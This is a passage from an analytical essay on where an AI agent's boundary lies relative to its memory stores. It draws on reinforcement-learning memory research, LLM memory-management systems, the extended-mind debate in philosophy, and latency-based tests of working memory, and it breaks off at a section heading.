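The shared document is the hardest case to classify. On Wednesday afternoon the agent can rewrite the whole draft, so it has complete control for that session, but it can't ensure that the draft will be the same on Thursday. Someone who only cares about a single session could reasonably count the document as part of the agent, but over the five days it belongs to the environment.

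Read strictly, the rule only excludes what the agent can't change, so the notes file can be inside the agent but need not be. An empty file that the agent could fill with random digits would pass as easily as the notes do. Sutton and Barto also describe the boundary as the limit of the agent's absolute control, which suggests a stronger reading, that whatever the agent fully controls is inside. On that reading, the empty file would be part of the agent too.

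### Are the weights outside the agent?

The rule can count the notes file as part of the agent and the weights as part of its environment, which seems absurd because the weights are involved in every decision. The obvious reply is that the rule applies to what the agent chooses, and the weights are what make the choices. This fits Sutton and Barto's definition of the agent, which already includes the decision maker before the rule is applied. Their robots don't select their own policies by taking an action, and nobody concludes that a robot's policy is part of its environment.

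In other words, the rule applies only to things that a decision maker might act on. The reply seems right about the weights, but it is hard to limit it to them. The standing instruction to read the notes each morning also helps produce the agent's choices, and the agent can't change it. If the weights are exempt from the rule because they help produce choices, there is some case for exempting the instruction too.

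The weights define a function that takes the instruction as one of its inputs. If the instruction never changes, the weights and the instruction together also define a function, which takes everything else in the context window as its input. Both groupings are mathematically correct, so we have to decide what the decision maker is before we can use the rule. For the example agent, the model is the obvious choice, perhaps along with its standing instructions. We can then use the rule to sort the other stores.

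### A policy that writes to its own memory

A memoryless policy chooses its action from the latest observation alone. To give it a memory, we can add the memory's content m to the observation o, and let the policy choose new content along with its action:

(aₜ, mₜ₊₁) = π(oₜ, mₜ)

Suppose a light at the start of a corridor signals left or right with equal probability. The agent sees the light, then takes three steps forward to a junction, where it can no longer see the light. Its fourth action is a turn, which earns a reward of 1 if it is in the direction the light signaled and nothing otherwise.

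Without memory, the junction looks the same whatever the light said, so the agent has to turn left with the same probability p in both cases. It is right with probability p if the light said left and 1 − p if the light said right. Its overall chance of success is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever the value of p. With one writable bit, this policy always succeeds:

| Observation | Bit | Action | New bit |
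|---|---|---|---|
| Light says left | 0 or 1 | Forward | 0 |
| Light says right | 0 or 1 | Forward | 1 |
| Corridor | 0 or 1 | Forward | Unchanged |
| Junction | 0 | Turn left | Unchanged |
| Junction | 1 | Turn right | Unchanged |

If the bit is inside the agent, the agent remembers the light's signal and recalls it at the junction. It has three possible actions (forward, left and right), and its decision at the junction depends on the light it saw three steps earlier.

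If the bit is outside the agent, the agent remembers nothing and carries a switch instead. Its first action is to walk forward while setting the switch. At the junction it looks at the switch and turns accordingly. It now has six possible actions, because each movement can be combined with either switch setting, and every decision depends only on what it can currently observe.

The movements and the success rate are the same in both descriptions, so we can't tell which is correct by watching the agent. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this in *The Act of Remembering*. An environment combined with a writable memory is equivalent to another environment that the agent can only partly observe, with the same probabilities of observations and rewards. They also prove that if the memory can hold enough to distinguish the situations that matter, the best memoryless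 policy does as well as the best policy with access to the full history. Drawing the agent's boundary narrowly therefore doesn't limit how well the agent could perform, as long as the store outside that boundary is good enough.

### The cost of a writing step

The location of the bit matters once writing takes time. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, multiplying each by a discount rate γ for every additional step before it arrives. If γ is 0.9, a reward that follows the fourth action is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 at the start. In the policy above, the agent writes while it walks and loses no time. If writing is a separate action, the agent has to stop at the light to set the bit, unless the bit already has the right value. The turn then becomes its fifth action, and the reward is worth only 0.9⁴ = 0.656. Using the bit is still better than guessing at the junction, which is worth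 half of 0.729, or about 0.365.

Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling compare these two designs in *Learning Policies with External Memory*. Separate writing steps add one action for each bit, while combining writing with movement doubles the number of actions for each bit. With three movements and ten bits, the agent has 13 actions if writing is separate and 3,072 if it is combined. They therefore usually prefer separate steps, and suggest not discounting them to make up for the extra time they take. In the corridor, this brings the reward back to 0.729.

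This exemption is effectively a decision about the boundary. A designer who exempts writing steps from discounting treats them as internal events that take no time in the environment, rather than like any other action. Testers of language-model agents face the same decision. If a tester allows the example agent 200 tool calls and counts those that read or write its notes, the agent has fewer calls left for research than one that could keep the same information in its context window.

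### Why writable bits are hard to use

Peshkin and colleagues call their bits external memory, but they also describe the bits and the learner as two components of one agent. The whole agent has memory even though the learner inside it is memoryless. They compare the arrangement to tying a string around a finger.

One of their test problems has a cart that drives from an unloading place to a loading place and back. The cart can't see whether it is loaded, so at the places in between it can't tell which way to go. They gave the learner one bit, with one action to set it and another to clear it, and compared two learning algorithms, SARSA and VAPS. On a route with five locations, they averaged 50 runs of 1,000 trials each. Most runs of either algorithm found the shortest trip of nine steps, though a few later lost it.

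They then added a second loading place where the cart received a penalty for loading. VAPS still consistently came close to the best policy, but SARSA did not. After a bad trial, SARSA assigned equal blame to every action, whereas VAPS assigned more to the unusual action that had caused the trouble. So a learner can learn to use a writable bit in a small problem, but its success depends on how it assigns blame.

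Toro Icarte and colleagues found that even one bit of memory can be too hard for an agent to learn to use. In one of their problems, an agent on a grid has to reach a cookie, but an invisible force turns nine in ten upward moves into downward ones until the agent presses a button. A single bit could record whether the force is on, but neither of the two standard algorithms they tried learned to use the bit reliably.

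Their first reason is that the number of possible writes doubles with each additional bit. Their second is that an agent that can write anything can record something that never happened. It might set the bit to "force off" before it has touched the button. Because "force off" has tended to lead quickly to the cookie, the agent may value writing it more than going to the button. Learning can then become unstable. In a related task, one algorithm kept switching between the best policy and one that earned no reward.

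The example agent could make a similar mistake by writing "the museum has confirmed the higher figure" in its notes before the museum replies. On Thursday the model would read this line and have no reason to look for the reply.

To avoid the problem, Toro Icarte and colleagues restricted what the agent could write. They compared four kinds of memory, where k is the size:

| Memory | What it holds | What the agent decides |
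|---|---|---|
| Bk | k bits | The value of every bit at each step |
| Kk | The last k observations | Nothing |
| Ok | k saved observations | Whether to save the current observation |
| OAk | k saved observations, each with the action taken | Whether to save the current pair |

An agent with an Ok or OAk memory may fail to save something useful, but it can save only events that occurred. In most of the tests, these memories did better than freely writable bits. They also did better than an LSTM, a neural network that carries its own internal state from one step to the next. In two corridor-like environments, agents with O6 and OA6 memories solved the tasks, while agents with an LSTM did no better than chance. In two further grid tasks, O3 and OA3 reached good solutions in all 30 runs, while about half the LSTM runs ended with poor policies. On ordinary processors, training was 1.06 to 9.85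 times faster with an Ok memory than with an LSTM.

The results on two Atari games were more mixed. O3 did about as well as keeping the last three observations in Pong, and better than an LSTM in Seaquest, but OA3 did badly with the main learning algorithm. Toro Icarte and colleagues also prove that an agent may fail to find the best policy even when its memory is large enough to represent it.

These findings count against the rule of arbitrary change. The freely writable bits pass it completely but were hard to use. An Ok memory fails a strict reading of the rule, because the agent chooses whether to save an observation but not what the observation is. It was still the better memory. Human memory would fail too, since nobody can decide to remember Tuesday's meeting as having happened on Monday.

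A weaker requirement seems more sensible. The agent must control whether the store keeps something, but it need not choose the content. The notes file still passes and the archive still fails, but the mailbox now comes close to passing, because the agent can keep or delete the museum's reply even though it can't choose what the reply says. For a designer, the more useful lesson may be to add a tool that copies a passage from a source into the notes word for word. The line about the 1962 figures would then include the sources' own words, and the model could check its summary against them.

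### Training language agents to edit their memory

Language models have an advantage over these learners because they can already read and write notes, but some still manage their own memory badly. Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory as Action*, gave OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, two leading models at the time, a tool for editing their context windows. The models often left the tool unused, called it repeatedly or lost track of the task after an edit.

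Their method, MemAct, trains a model to use the tool. Each record in the context window contains an action and its result, and has an identifier. The model can either act on its task, for example by searching, or choose a memory action. A memory action lists the identifiers I of the records to delete and supplies a note c to keep:

Hₜ₊₁ = {z in Hₜ whose identifier is not in I} + c

Here Hₜ is the content of the context window at step t. The model first learns from successful examples, then by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for completing a task. Zhang and colleagues allowed 40 steps per task and counted memory actions toward that limit, without the kind of exemption that Peshkin and colleagues suggest.

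They tested the agents on tasks that combined between two and eight separate questions. Every agent in this table except Qwen3-235B used the same 14-billion-parameter model:

| Agent | Average accuracy | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| MemAct | 59.1% | 82,000 |
| MemAct with edits on a fixed schedule | 58.2% | 70,000 |
| Search-R1, with the same training but no memory actions | 51.4% | 193,000 |
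| Qwen3-235B, a much larger model | 53.1% | 167,000 |

The comparison with Search-R1 is the most informative because the two agents differ only in their memory actions. Those actions added 7.7 percentage points on average, and 15 points on tasks with eight questions. On single-question tasks, the two agents were almost equal, at 53.7 and 53.5 per cent. The fixed schedule, which forced an edit every five turns, was less than a point behind. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from clearing the context window regularly, and much less from letting the model decide when to clear it.

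However, once the model has replaced a record with a summary, it can't recover the details, and it may delete something it needs later. The reward comes only at the end of the task, so it is hard to tell during training which deletion caused a failure. SARSA had much the same difficulty in the cart problem.

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-R1*, trained models to manage a store outside the context window. One model, the Memory Manager, receives a new piece of information x and related entries from the old memory M, then chooses an operation o and new content m′:

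(o, m′) ~ π(· | x, M)

The operation can add, update or delete an entry, or do nothing. A second model, the Answer Agent, retrieves 60 entries for each question, picks out the relevant ones and answers. The Manager's reward during training depends on whether the Answer Agent answers correctly, so nobody has to label each edit as good or bad.

In one conversation, Andrew mentioned that he had adopted a dog, Buddy, and later mentioned another, Scout. An untrained memory manager treated this as a contradiction and deleted the entry about Buddy, while the trained one updated the entry to include both dogs.

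Yan and colleagues trained Memory-R1 on only 152 questions about long conversations and tested it on 1,307. Using LLaMA-3.1-8B, they compared it with Mem0, an existing memory system. On two measures of word overlap with the correct answer, Memory-R1 scored 45.02 (F1) and 37.51 (BLEU-1), compared with 30.41 and 22.22 for Mem0. A language model that judged the answers scored Memory-R1 at 62.74 and Mem0 at 45.68. Better editing accounts for only part of the gain, because they also trained the Answer Agent. A version trained to imitate GPT-5's examples, without reinforcement learning, already scored 58.76 with the judge.

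Memory-R1 also shows that the result of the control test depends on what we count as the agent. Its Memory Manager can change the store but doesn't answer questions, while its Answer Agent relies on the store to answer them but can't change it. The store therefore fails the test if the agent is only the Answer Agent, but passes if the agent includes both models.

Other systems move control further from the model that does the task. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Controlled Process*, leave the language model unchanged and add a small controller called MemCon. MemCon looks up the current situation in a table and decides whether to retrieve memories, suggest a plan that worked before, merge or delete entries, or do nothing. For example, if the agent has repeated the same action, MemCon can search the memory again with a different query. MemCon learns from whether each task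 succeeds.

With GPT-4.1-mini, MemCon raised average success on six benchmarks by 2.6 to 4.2 percentage points over G-Memory, an existing system, while using 10.9 to 24.1 per cent fewer input tokens. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a separate memory agent that reads the acting agent's recent history at fixed intervals. The memory agent, not the acting agent, maintains a memory bank and decides whether to insert anything into the acting agent's next call.

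We can't rank these designs because the researchers used different models and tasks. But MemCon's gains are some evidence that a store can help as memory even if the model using it has no control over it. Under the narrow boundary, such a store fails the control test. It can pass only if the agent also includes the controller. The designers would probably describe their system that way.

### A boundary that moves as control grows

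In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta (2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. MemAct seems to be an example. The model had a tool for editing its context window before training but used it badly, and training taught it to delete what it didn't need. Its permissions didn't change, so the boundary moved only if control requires skill as well as permission.

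A test of how much damage an agent could do should be based on its permissions, because an agent can ruin a file without any skill at editing it. A test of how well an agent will remember things should also measure how well it uses those permissions.

An agent can also lose control of a store. If the two editors gained write access to the example agent's notes on Wednesday night, the file would no longer pass the strict test on Thursday, even if they never opened it. If a newer model took over instead, the file would still pass, but the new model might be better or worse at keeping notes. A result therefore applies only to a particular model with particular permissions, and the test needs repeating when either changes.

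## Testing a store by the role it plays

An empty file can pass the control test, because that test depends only on what the agent can change. Another test is based on what the store does for the agent. It comes from a philosophy paper, *The extended mind*, in which Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that a notebook can hold some of a person's beliefs if it does the job memory normally does.

### Inga, Otto and the notebook

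Clark and Chalmers begin with three people judging whether a shape on a screen will fit a slot. One rotates the shape in her head. Another presses a button that rotates it on the screen. The third, in the future, uses a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does. If the implant's work counts as thinking, Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently, because the computation is the same and only its location differs. Being outside the skull can't justify the distinction, since the question is whether thinking stops at the skull.

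They generalize this into what is now usually called the parity principle: when part of the world does something that we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the thinking.

Their best-known example extends the claim to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere to write down what he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto, too, believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook.

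Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative account, in which Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook and learned the address when he read it. They reply that this adds a needless step to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does. Nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and only the notebook could explain why he and Otto go to different places.

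"The Extended Mind" considers several ways in which Otto might differ from Inga. His notebook could be stolen, and he can't read it in the shower. But a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and she can't recall much while she is asleep. Otto also has to look at a page, whereas Inga just remembers. The paper replies that calling this perception assumes the notebook is outside the system, which is the point in dispute. It mentions the machine in *The Terminator*, which sees the information it recalls displayed in front of it. The example agent is in a similar position, because everything it retrieves arrives as text in its context window.

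### Four questions about a store

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case so clear. Here they are as questions about a digital store:

1. Constant use: when the store holds something relevant, does the agent rarely act without consulting it?
2. Easy access: can the agent get the information without difficulty?
3. Automatic endorsement: does the agent accept what it retrieves without checking it?
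4. Earlier endorsement: is the information there because the agent once accepted it?

Clark and Chalmers require a person to have consciously endorsed the information earlier, but the question leaves out consciousness because nobody has established whether language models are conscious. Clark and Chalmers are also unsure whether to require earlier endorsement at all, since a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

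| Question | Private notes file | Shared document | Internet archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Mostly. The agent reads it every morning but may not reopen it after compaction | Mostly, for questions about the draft | No. The model gave the year of the railway act without looking it up |
| Easy access | Yes, with one tool call | Yes, with one tool call | Yes for a saved address, but otherwise the agent has to search |
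| Automatic endorsement | Usually | Perhaps for its own sentences, but it has reason to check the editors' | No. Sources can disagree, as they do about 1962 |
| Earlier endorsement | Yes, unless someone has altered the file | Only for its own sentences | No |

The notes file does well on the test and the archive does badly. The shared document gets a mixed result because, unlike Otto's notebook, it has several authors. The test makes more sense applied to each sentence than to the whole document. If the document records who wrote what, the agent's own surviving sentences are reasonable candidates for memory, but the editor's new sentence is not.

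The archive page that the agent read on Monday comes closer to meeting the condition than the rest of the archive does. The agent may have accepted the page's content, but that isn't why the page is in the archive. A passage that the agent had copied into its notes would meet the condition.

### When the answers disagree

Suppose that on Monday the agent also saved a list of railway companies' abbreviations. The list is always one tool call away, but the agent has kept writing about these companies without opening it. Clark and Chalmers discuss a similar case with a Filofax, a ring-bound personal organiser. If its owner often answers "I don't know" without opening it, its contents count less clearly as the owner's beliefs. The list of abbreviations is therefore more like a reference book on a shelf than a memory. A designer could use the logs to count how often the agent acted without opening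 a store that held something relevant.

The standing instructions have the opposite problem. They are in the context window every morning and the model normally follows them without question, so they meet every condition except earlier endorsement. If that condition were dropped, the instructions would count as part of the agent's memory even though someone else wrote them. That may be less odd than it sounds, because people also have beliefs they never decided to accept.

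The requirement that an agent has endorsed a note earlier matters most if someone tampers with the notes. An altered line would count as someone else's message under this requirement, and as a false memory otherwise. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe what someone else had written in his notebook, but they don't answer. Keeping the requirement seems better for a designer concerned about security, because it gives them a reason to record where each line came from.

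Automatic endorsement makes a file more like memory, but it is a poor goal for a designer because an agent can trust its notes far more than it should. If the example agent were told to check every note against its source, it would probably be more reliable. The file would also score lower on this question, even with its contents unchanged, because the role test describes how an agent uses a store.

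These conditions don't add up to a strict definition. Clark and Chalmers expect the word "belief" to apply less and less clearly as a case loses these features, and they accept that some cases in between may have no definite answer. (Easy access could also be read as a limit on how long retrieval takes.)

### Can a store be connected without being a part?

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, mock the argument with a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that two things can affect each other closely without one being part of the other. The nerve cells that lead into a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. Similarly, someone could always carry a notebook, use it constantly and trust it completely, and the notebook might still be only a tool. Adams and Aizawa use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy"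 for the mistake of inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are closely coupled.

Adams and Aizawa think that whether something is part of a thinking process depends on what kind of thing it is. They require the process to involve some content whose meaning doesn't come from social convention, and to be the right kind of causal process. A stop sign's meaning is conventional because people could agree to use a different sign, but they can't agree on what a group of neurones will mean because they have no way to pick out the right neurones. On the second requirement, Adams and Aizawa argue that brains process information differently from the tools people use, and that tools differ so much from one another that a single science of brains and tools is unlikely. They accept that thinking could extend beyond the brain in principle, but argue that the evidence suggests it doesn't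 now.

Andy Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*. He agrees that a pencil can't think, but notes that neither can a single neurone in a monkey's visual system. Coupling is supposed to make the notebook part of a larger thinking system, not a thinker itself. He also denies that any connection will do, since most of the original paper was about which kinds of connection are close enough. He argues that even if only certain things are suited to be parts of a mind, something has to determine whose mind they belong to, and it is hard to see what could do this except some kind of coupling.

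This seems to answer the charge of a simple fallacy. The last point is especially useful for software. If an engineer copies the example agent and its notes on Wednesday night, the two notes files on Thursday are the same kind of thing and have the same contents, so only their connections determine which copy each file belongs to.

It is harder to say whether Clark owes Adams and Aizawa an account of what makes a process cognitive. But their requirement about content wouldn't help much with the example agent. The notes file and the context window both contain English sentences, which get their meaning by convention. If convention keeps the notes out of the agent's thinking, it should keep out the text in the context window too. The requirement therefore can't justify the narrow boundary, which separates the two.

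### Does calling it memory add anything?

Robert Rupert makes a different objection in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004). He compares the extended view with a more modest one, on which thinking happens inside the organism but depends heavily on outside aids. The modest view can explain Otto's behaviour too, and requires a smaller change to how psychologists describe the mind. Rupert therefore sees no gain in calling the notebook part of Otto's memory.

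Clark and Chalmers's best reply is the argument about the needless step, but for the example agent its strength depends on who wants the explanation. If an editor asks why the agent emailed the railway museum on Wednesday, it is enough to say that it knew two sources disagreed and wanted to find out which was right. An engineer looking for a fault needs the individual steps, because any of them can fail: the model requested the file, the harness returned it, and the model accepted the line about 1962. Clark and Chalmers call the step redundant because the notebook is a constant in Otto's life, but an engineer can change an agent's notes file between sessions. Rupert's view therefore seems more useful to someone who plans to change the stores, and the extended view to someone who can rely on them staying in place.

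Rupert also argues that human memory has detailed features a notebook lacks. For example, people who have learned to pair one word with another find it harder to learn a new partner for the same word. Replacing an entry in a notebook causes no such interference. Whether this matters depends on how precisely the two roles have to match. A notebook matches memory if the role is to keep information and guide action, but not if the role includes every known effect in the psychology of recall. Kirchhoff argues in *Extended cognition and constitution* that arguments from matching roles either cannot settle how much detail to require or risk including too much.

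Some defenders of the extended mind don't require such a match. *Enacting Media* describes this as a "second wave" of the theory, in which outside stores matter because they complement what the brain can do. The notes file complements the model because it keeps exact text overnight. But a calculator also complements the model, and it stores nothing, so complementing the model can't be enough to make something memory.

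In *Is External Memory Memory?* (2012), Kourken Michaelian argues that human memory itself fails most of the conditions. People forget things, so the information isn't always available, and they judge what comes to mind before accepting it, so endorsement isn't automatic. More realistic conditions would admit much the same external stores, but he thinks they would still leave out what memory is for. Human memory also helps people imagine events and plan for the future, and he concludes that external stores perform a different function.

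This is a stricter requirement than anything in Otto's case. The example agent's notes file preserves the line about 1962 but doesn't combine it with other lines or imagine what the museum might reply. The model could do both after reading the file. So the file alone would probably fail Michaelian's requirement, while the file and the model together might have a better chance. His argument also gives designers a reason not to copy Otto too closely, since an agent that checks what it retrieves may be more like a person in that respect.

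### Does the whole internet become memory?

Philosophers use the term "cognitive bloat" for the worry that if a notebook can be part of someone's memory, every website they could look up should be too. Clark and Chalmers reply that the internet probably fails several of their conditions, unless a person is "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting".

Few people in 1998 fit that exception, but a software agent easily could. If a designer told the example agent to search the archive before writing each sentence and to accept the top result, the archive would meet the conditions of constant use, easy access and automatic endorsement. Only the condition of earlier endorsement would keep billions of pages that the agent has never read from counting as its memory, and Clark and Chalmers are least sure about that condition. Anyone applying their test to agents should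 probably require it, even if it would also exclude a few human beliefs.

Clark and Chalmers also allow that one person's beliefs can be stored in another's memory, as when a waiter at a favourite restaurant remembers which meals a customer likes. The railway museum is a much weaker case, because the agent has written to it only once and would have no reason to accept the museum's reply if another source contradicted it.

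### An agent whose beliefs are in dispute

Otto's case is about belief. Clark and Chalmers can assume that Inga has beliefs, but nobody can assume that a language model does. They make two distinct claims, that some thinking takes place outside the head and that some beliefs are located there. Brie Gertler, who discusses their argument in detail, calls the claim about beliefs more contentious.

The comparison can work without assuming that either agent has beliefs. Suppose a second agent does the same railway report in a single session, with a context window large enough to hold all five days. On Wednesday this agent still has the line about 1962 in its context window, and it emails the museum. The example agent reads the same line from its notes and sends the same email. If the line counts as memory for the second agent, that is a reason to count it as memory for the example agent too, because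 it plays the same role for both.

Testing the notes file by the role it plays supports only the claim that the file functions as memory. Someone can check this claim in the logs by looking at what the agent stored, when it consulted the file and whether the contents changed what it did. The claim that the file is part of a mind also requires that the agent have a mind and that the reply to Adams and Aizawa succeed. A person who thinks that language models have no minds can still accept that a file on a disk functions as memory for one of them.

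Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, apply Otto's case to a real system. They suggest that readers who object to calling a language model a mind can talk about extended computation instead. Their system, Digital Andy, answers questions about Clark's philosophy using GPT-3.5 and a database of 58 of his publications. A separate app compares each question with passages in the database, adds the closest matches (20 paragraphs, for example) to the prompt, and sends it to the model.

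Digital Andy resembles Otto, because both rely on an outside store for what they say or do. But Smart and colleagues noticed that some of the stored material was already in the model. When they turned retrieval off and asked "Who is Otto?", the model described the name's Germanic origins. When they also told it to impersonate Clark, it correctly identified the man with the notebook. They call this overlap the redundancy problem. Otto, by contrast, presumably has the museum's address only in his notebook.

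They argue that redundancy doesn't rule out an extended system if the retrieved text still affects the answer. Someone who can multiply in their head may still use pen and paper. The text did seem to matter for Digital Andy, which connected a puzzle called the Dark Room Problem to Clark's work on prediction only when retrieval was on. The test had 20 questions, and the researchers judged the answers informally. The example agent probably has the year of the railway act in its archive as well as in the model's weights, but the archive played no part when the model supplied the year from its weights.

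Their more serious doubt is about who starts the retrieval. Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas Digital Andy's model receives whatever the app has chosen. Smart and colleagues call this the agency problem and conclude that Digital Andy doesn't qualify as an extended system, though not all three agree about the problem's importance. They think newer systems, in which the model decides when to search, avoid it.

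The example agent's model requests its own notes, so it is closer to Otto, although it follows an instruction to make the morning request. The verdict on Digital Andy also depends on treating the model alone as the agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) counts the harness as part of the agent. Digital Andy's app builds the prompt, as a harness does, so by that definition the app could be part of the agent, and the agent would be starting its own retrieval. The role test therefore has the same weakness as the control test, because someone has to decide what the agent is before asking what the store does for it.

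### When the agent is someone else's notebook

Clark returned to the extended mind in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), which is about human minds. He argues that people have always built thinking systems out of their brains and outside resources, and that we should see generative AI as part of this history. In an interview that Downes (2025) quotes, he says that outside information counts as part of a person's extended mind when it is properly integrated with what their biological core knows. He expects people to get used to this as they use more personalised AI.

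The example agent could play the role of the notebook, and one of its human editors the role of Otto. If she asks it every day what the report says about a railway line and accepts its answers, it meets the conditions of constant use, easy access and automatic endorsement. The condition of earlier endorsement is harder to meet, because a language model can produce a sentence that nobody has ever accepted, whereas Otto's notebook returns what he wrote in it. The editor therefore has a good reason to check the agent's answers.

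According to New Scientist, Clark is also concerned that people who extend their minds with online AI services become vulnerable if those services go down. The editor could lose access to both the agent and its notes in the same outage. The notes file might be part of both the agent's memory and the editor's, since the agent uses it to keep track of its work and the editor relies on the agent to tell her what it contains.

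## Testing a store by its speed and organisation

Clark and Chalmers require easy access to a store but don't say how easy it has to be. Two papers from 2026 suggest measuring ease of access for software agents, one by how long a lookup takes and the other by how many pages the agent has to read before it finds what it needs.

### How many lookups fit into a step

Khan and Lipizzi (2026) propose in their July preprint, *Memory in the Loop*, that a store outside the model can count as working memory, which holds what an agent is using for its current task. To qualify, the store has to be fast to read and write compared with one reasoning step, meaning a single call to the model, and the agent has to consult it as part of its loop.

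They derive both requirements from Clark and Chalmers. They interpret constant availability and easy access as a limit on time, and they make the loop responsible for consulting the store and accepting what it returns. The limit takes the form of a formula:

f_max = (b / (1 − b)) × (r / c)

Here b is the share of the agent's time that a designer allows for memory, r is the length of a reasoning step without lookups, c is the time one lookup takes, and f_max is the largest number of lookups the agent can make per step within that share. If the agent makes f lookups, the step takes r + fc, of which fc is spent on memory. Setting fc equal to b(r + fc) and solving for f gives the formula.

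A lookup in their system has two parts. An embedding program turns the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the store then finds the entries with the most similar numbers. Either part can run inside the agent's own program or on another computer across a network. With b = 0.1 and r = 1 second, memory gets 111 milliseconds per step, which allows:

| Where the two parts run | Time per lookup | Lookups per step |
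|---|---|---|
| Both inside the agent's program | 116.6 microseconds | About 953 |
| Store inside, embedding over a network | 202 milliseconds | 0.55 |
| Both over a network | 312 milliseconds | 0.36 |

An agent that can make fewer than one lookup per step has to ration its use of the store. Most of the delay in the two slower arrangements comes from the embedding, so moving only the store closer to the agent saves little time.

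Khan and Lipizzi also apply the formula to people. If a deliberate mental act takes about a second and access to working memory takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, the formula allows a person roughly 0.6 to 2 lookups per act. Otto's notebook takes seconds to consult, so they classify it as long-term memory. A store that fails their test may therefore still be another kind of memory.

The results depend heavily on the values of r and b. A one-second step is probably too short for many agents. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions with two coding agents. The median step produced 214 tokens. The agents' median speeds were about 47 and 34 tokens a second, which suggests that a step takes roughly five or six seconds. With a five-second step, even the slowest arrangement in the table allows 1.8 lookups.

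The designer chooses the share b, and agents often spend more than a tenth of their time on tools of all kinds. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) measured 16 to 37 per cent across three sets of tasks. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that the model itself took 71 to 98 per cent of the running time, which leaves 2 to 29 per cent for tools. If a designer allowed 30 per cent for memory, the slowest arrangement would fit 1.4 lookups into a one-second step. Changing b affects which of the three arrangements reach one lookup per step, but not their order.

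Khan and Lipizzi accept that a slow store can be working memory for a slow enough agent. So if an engineer gave the example agent a faster model on Wednesday night, a store could stop being working memory by Thursday, although neither the store nor its contents had changed.

The example agent's notes file has a different problem. The model has to make a tool call to read it, and that call takes a reasoning step. If we count that step as part of the lookup, c is at least as large as r, and the test allows at most one lookup for every nine steps, however fast the disk is. The notes file would pass only if the harness did the lookups itself and put the results in the context window.

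### Repeated work when the store is slow

Khan and Lipizzi tested whether a slower store makes an agent perform worse. A model received 24 security alerts, six in each of four turns, and decided whether to investigate each one. Half of the alerts repeated earlier ones in different words. The model could see only the last four exchanges, so some of its earlier work was out of view. Whenever it chose to investigate, ordinary code searched the store for the same investigation and blocked the new one if it found a match. The code had 100 milliseconds per turn for these lookups. Once too little time remained for another lookup, the model's choices went unchecked.

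They then added a delay to every lookup and left the rest of the system unchanged. The table gives averages over five sets of alerts. The last row shows a different design, which copies the store's contents into the context window at the start of each turn and makes no further checks.

| Added delay per lookup | Lookups within the budget | Repeats, gpt-5-nano | Repeats, gpt-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
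| None | 19 | 0.0 of 12 | 0.0 of 12 |
| 5 ms | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 17 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 30 ms | 8–9 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 ms | 4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| One reading per turn | Does not apply | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The rise in repeats follows largely from the fixed budget. A 110-millisecond lookup can't fit into 100 milliseconds, so at that speed the code never checked anything. The store's answers were the same at every speed. Khan and Lipizzi acknowledge this. They also ran a version with a scripted agent instead of a language model, in which repeats rose from 0 to 10 out of 10, and they present that version as arithmetic rather than a finding.

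The budget didn't determine how well the models would manage without the checks. They recognised only about 5 of the 12 repeats on their own, so the checks were useful. The code also never blocked a new investigation.

The size of the budget is harder to defend. Khan and Lipizzi justify 100 milliseconds as a tenth of a one-second step, but they apply it to a whole turn of six steps. Their formula allows 111 milliseconds per step, or 667 per turn. Six lookups in the slowest store, at 110 milliseconds each, take 660, so the agent would have had just about enough time to check every alert, though the real delays ran slightly over the intended ones. They tried larger budgets with gpt-5-nano, and repeats fell to 1.6 at 500 milliseconds, but they didn't try one large enough for all six lookups.

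The design with one reading per turn did almost as well as the fastest checks, and the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Even a slow store can support one reading per turn. This design can miss a repeat of something from the same turn, because the copy in the context window is already out of date. Khan and Lipizzi sensibly conclude that readings are too far apart if a mistake can happen between them.

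The example agent reads its notes every morning, so it knows most of what it did on earlier days. But suppose compaction removes Wednesday's email to the railway museum from the context window an hour after the agent sends it. The agent might then write to the museum again. If the harness searched the notes before sending any email, it could prevent the duplicate, provided the agent had recorded the first one. A lookup that took a second would work as well as a faster one, because agents don't send emails that often.

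Khan develops vxdb, the store used in these experiments, as the preprint discloses. He has an interest in showing that fast stores matter, but the main comparison is between locations, not products. Qdrant, another store, took 352 microseconds per lookup on the same computer, compared with 84.7 for vxdb. With a local embedding program, Qdrant would still allow nearly 290 lookups per one-second step. A more important weakness is that the delays were artificial, and nobody ran the agent against a real cloud store.

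### Recall with and without a store

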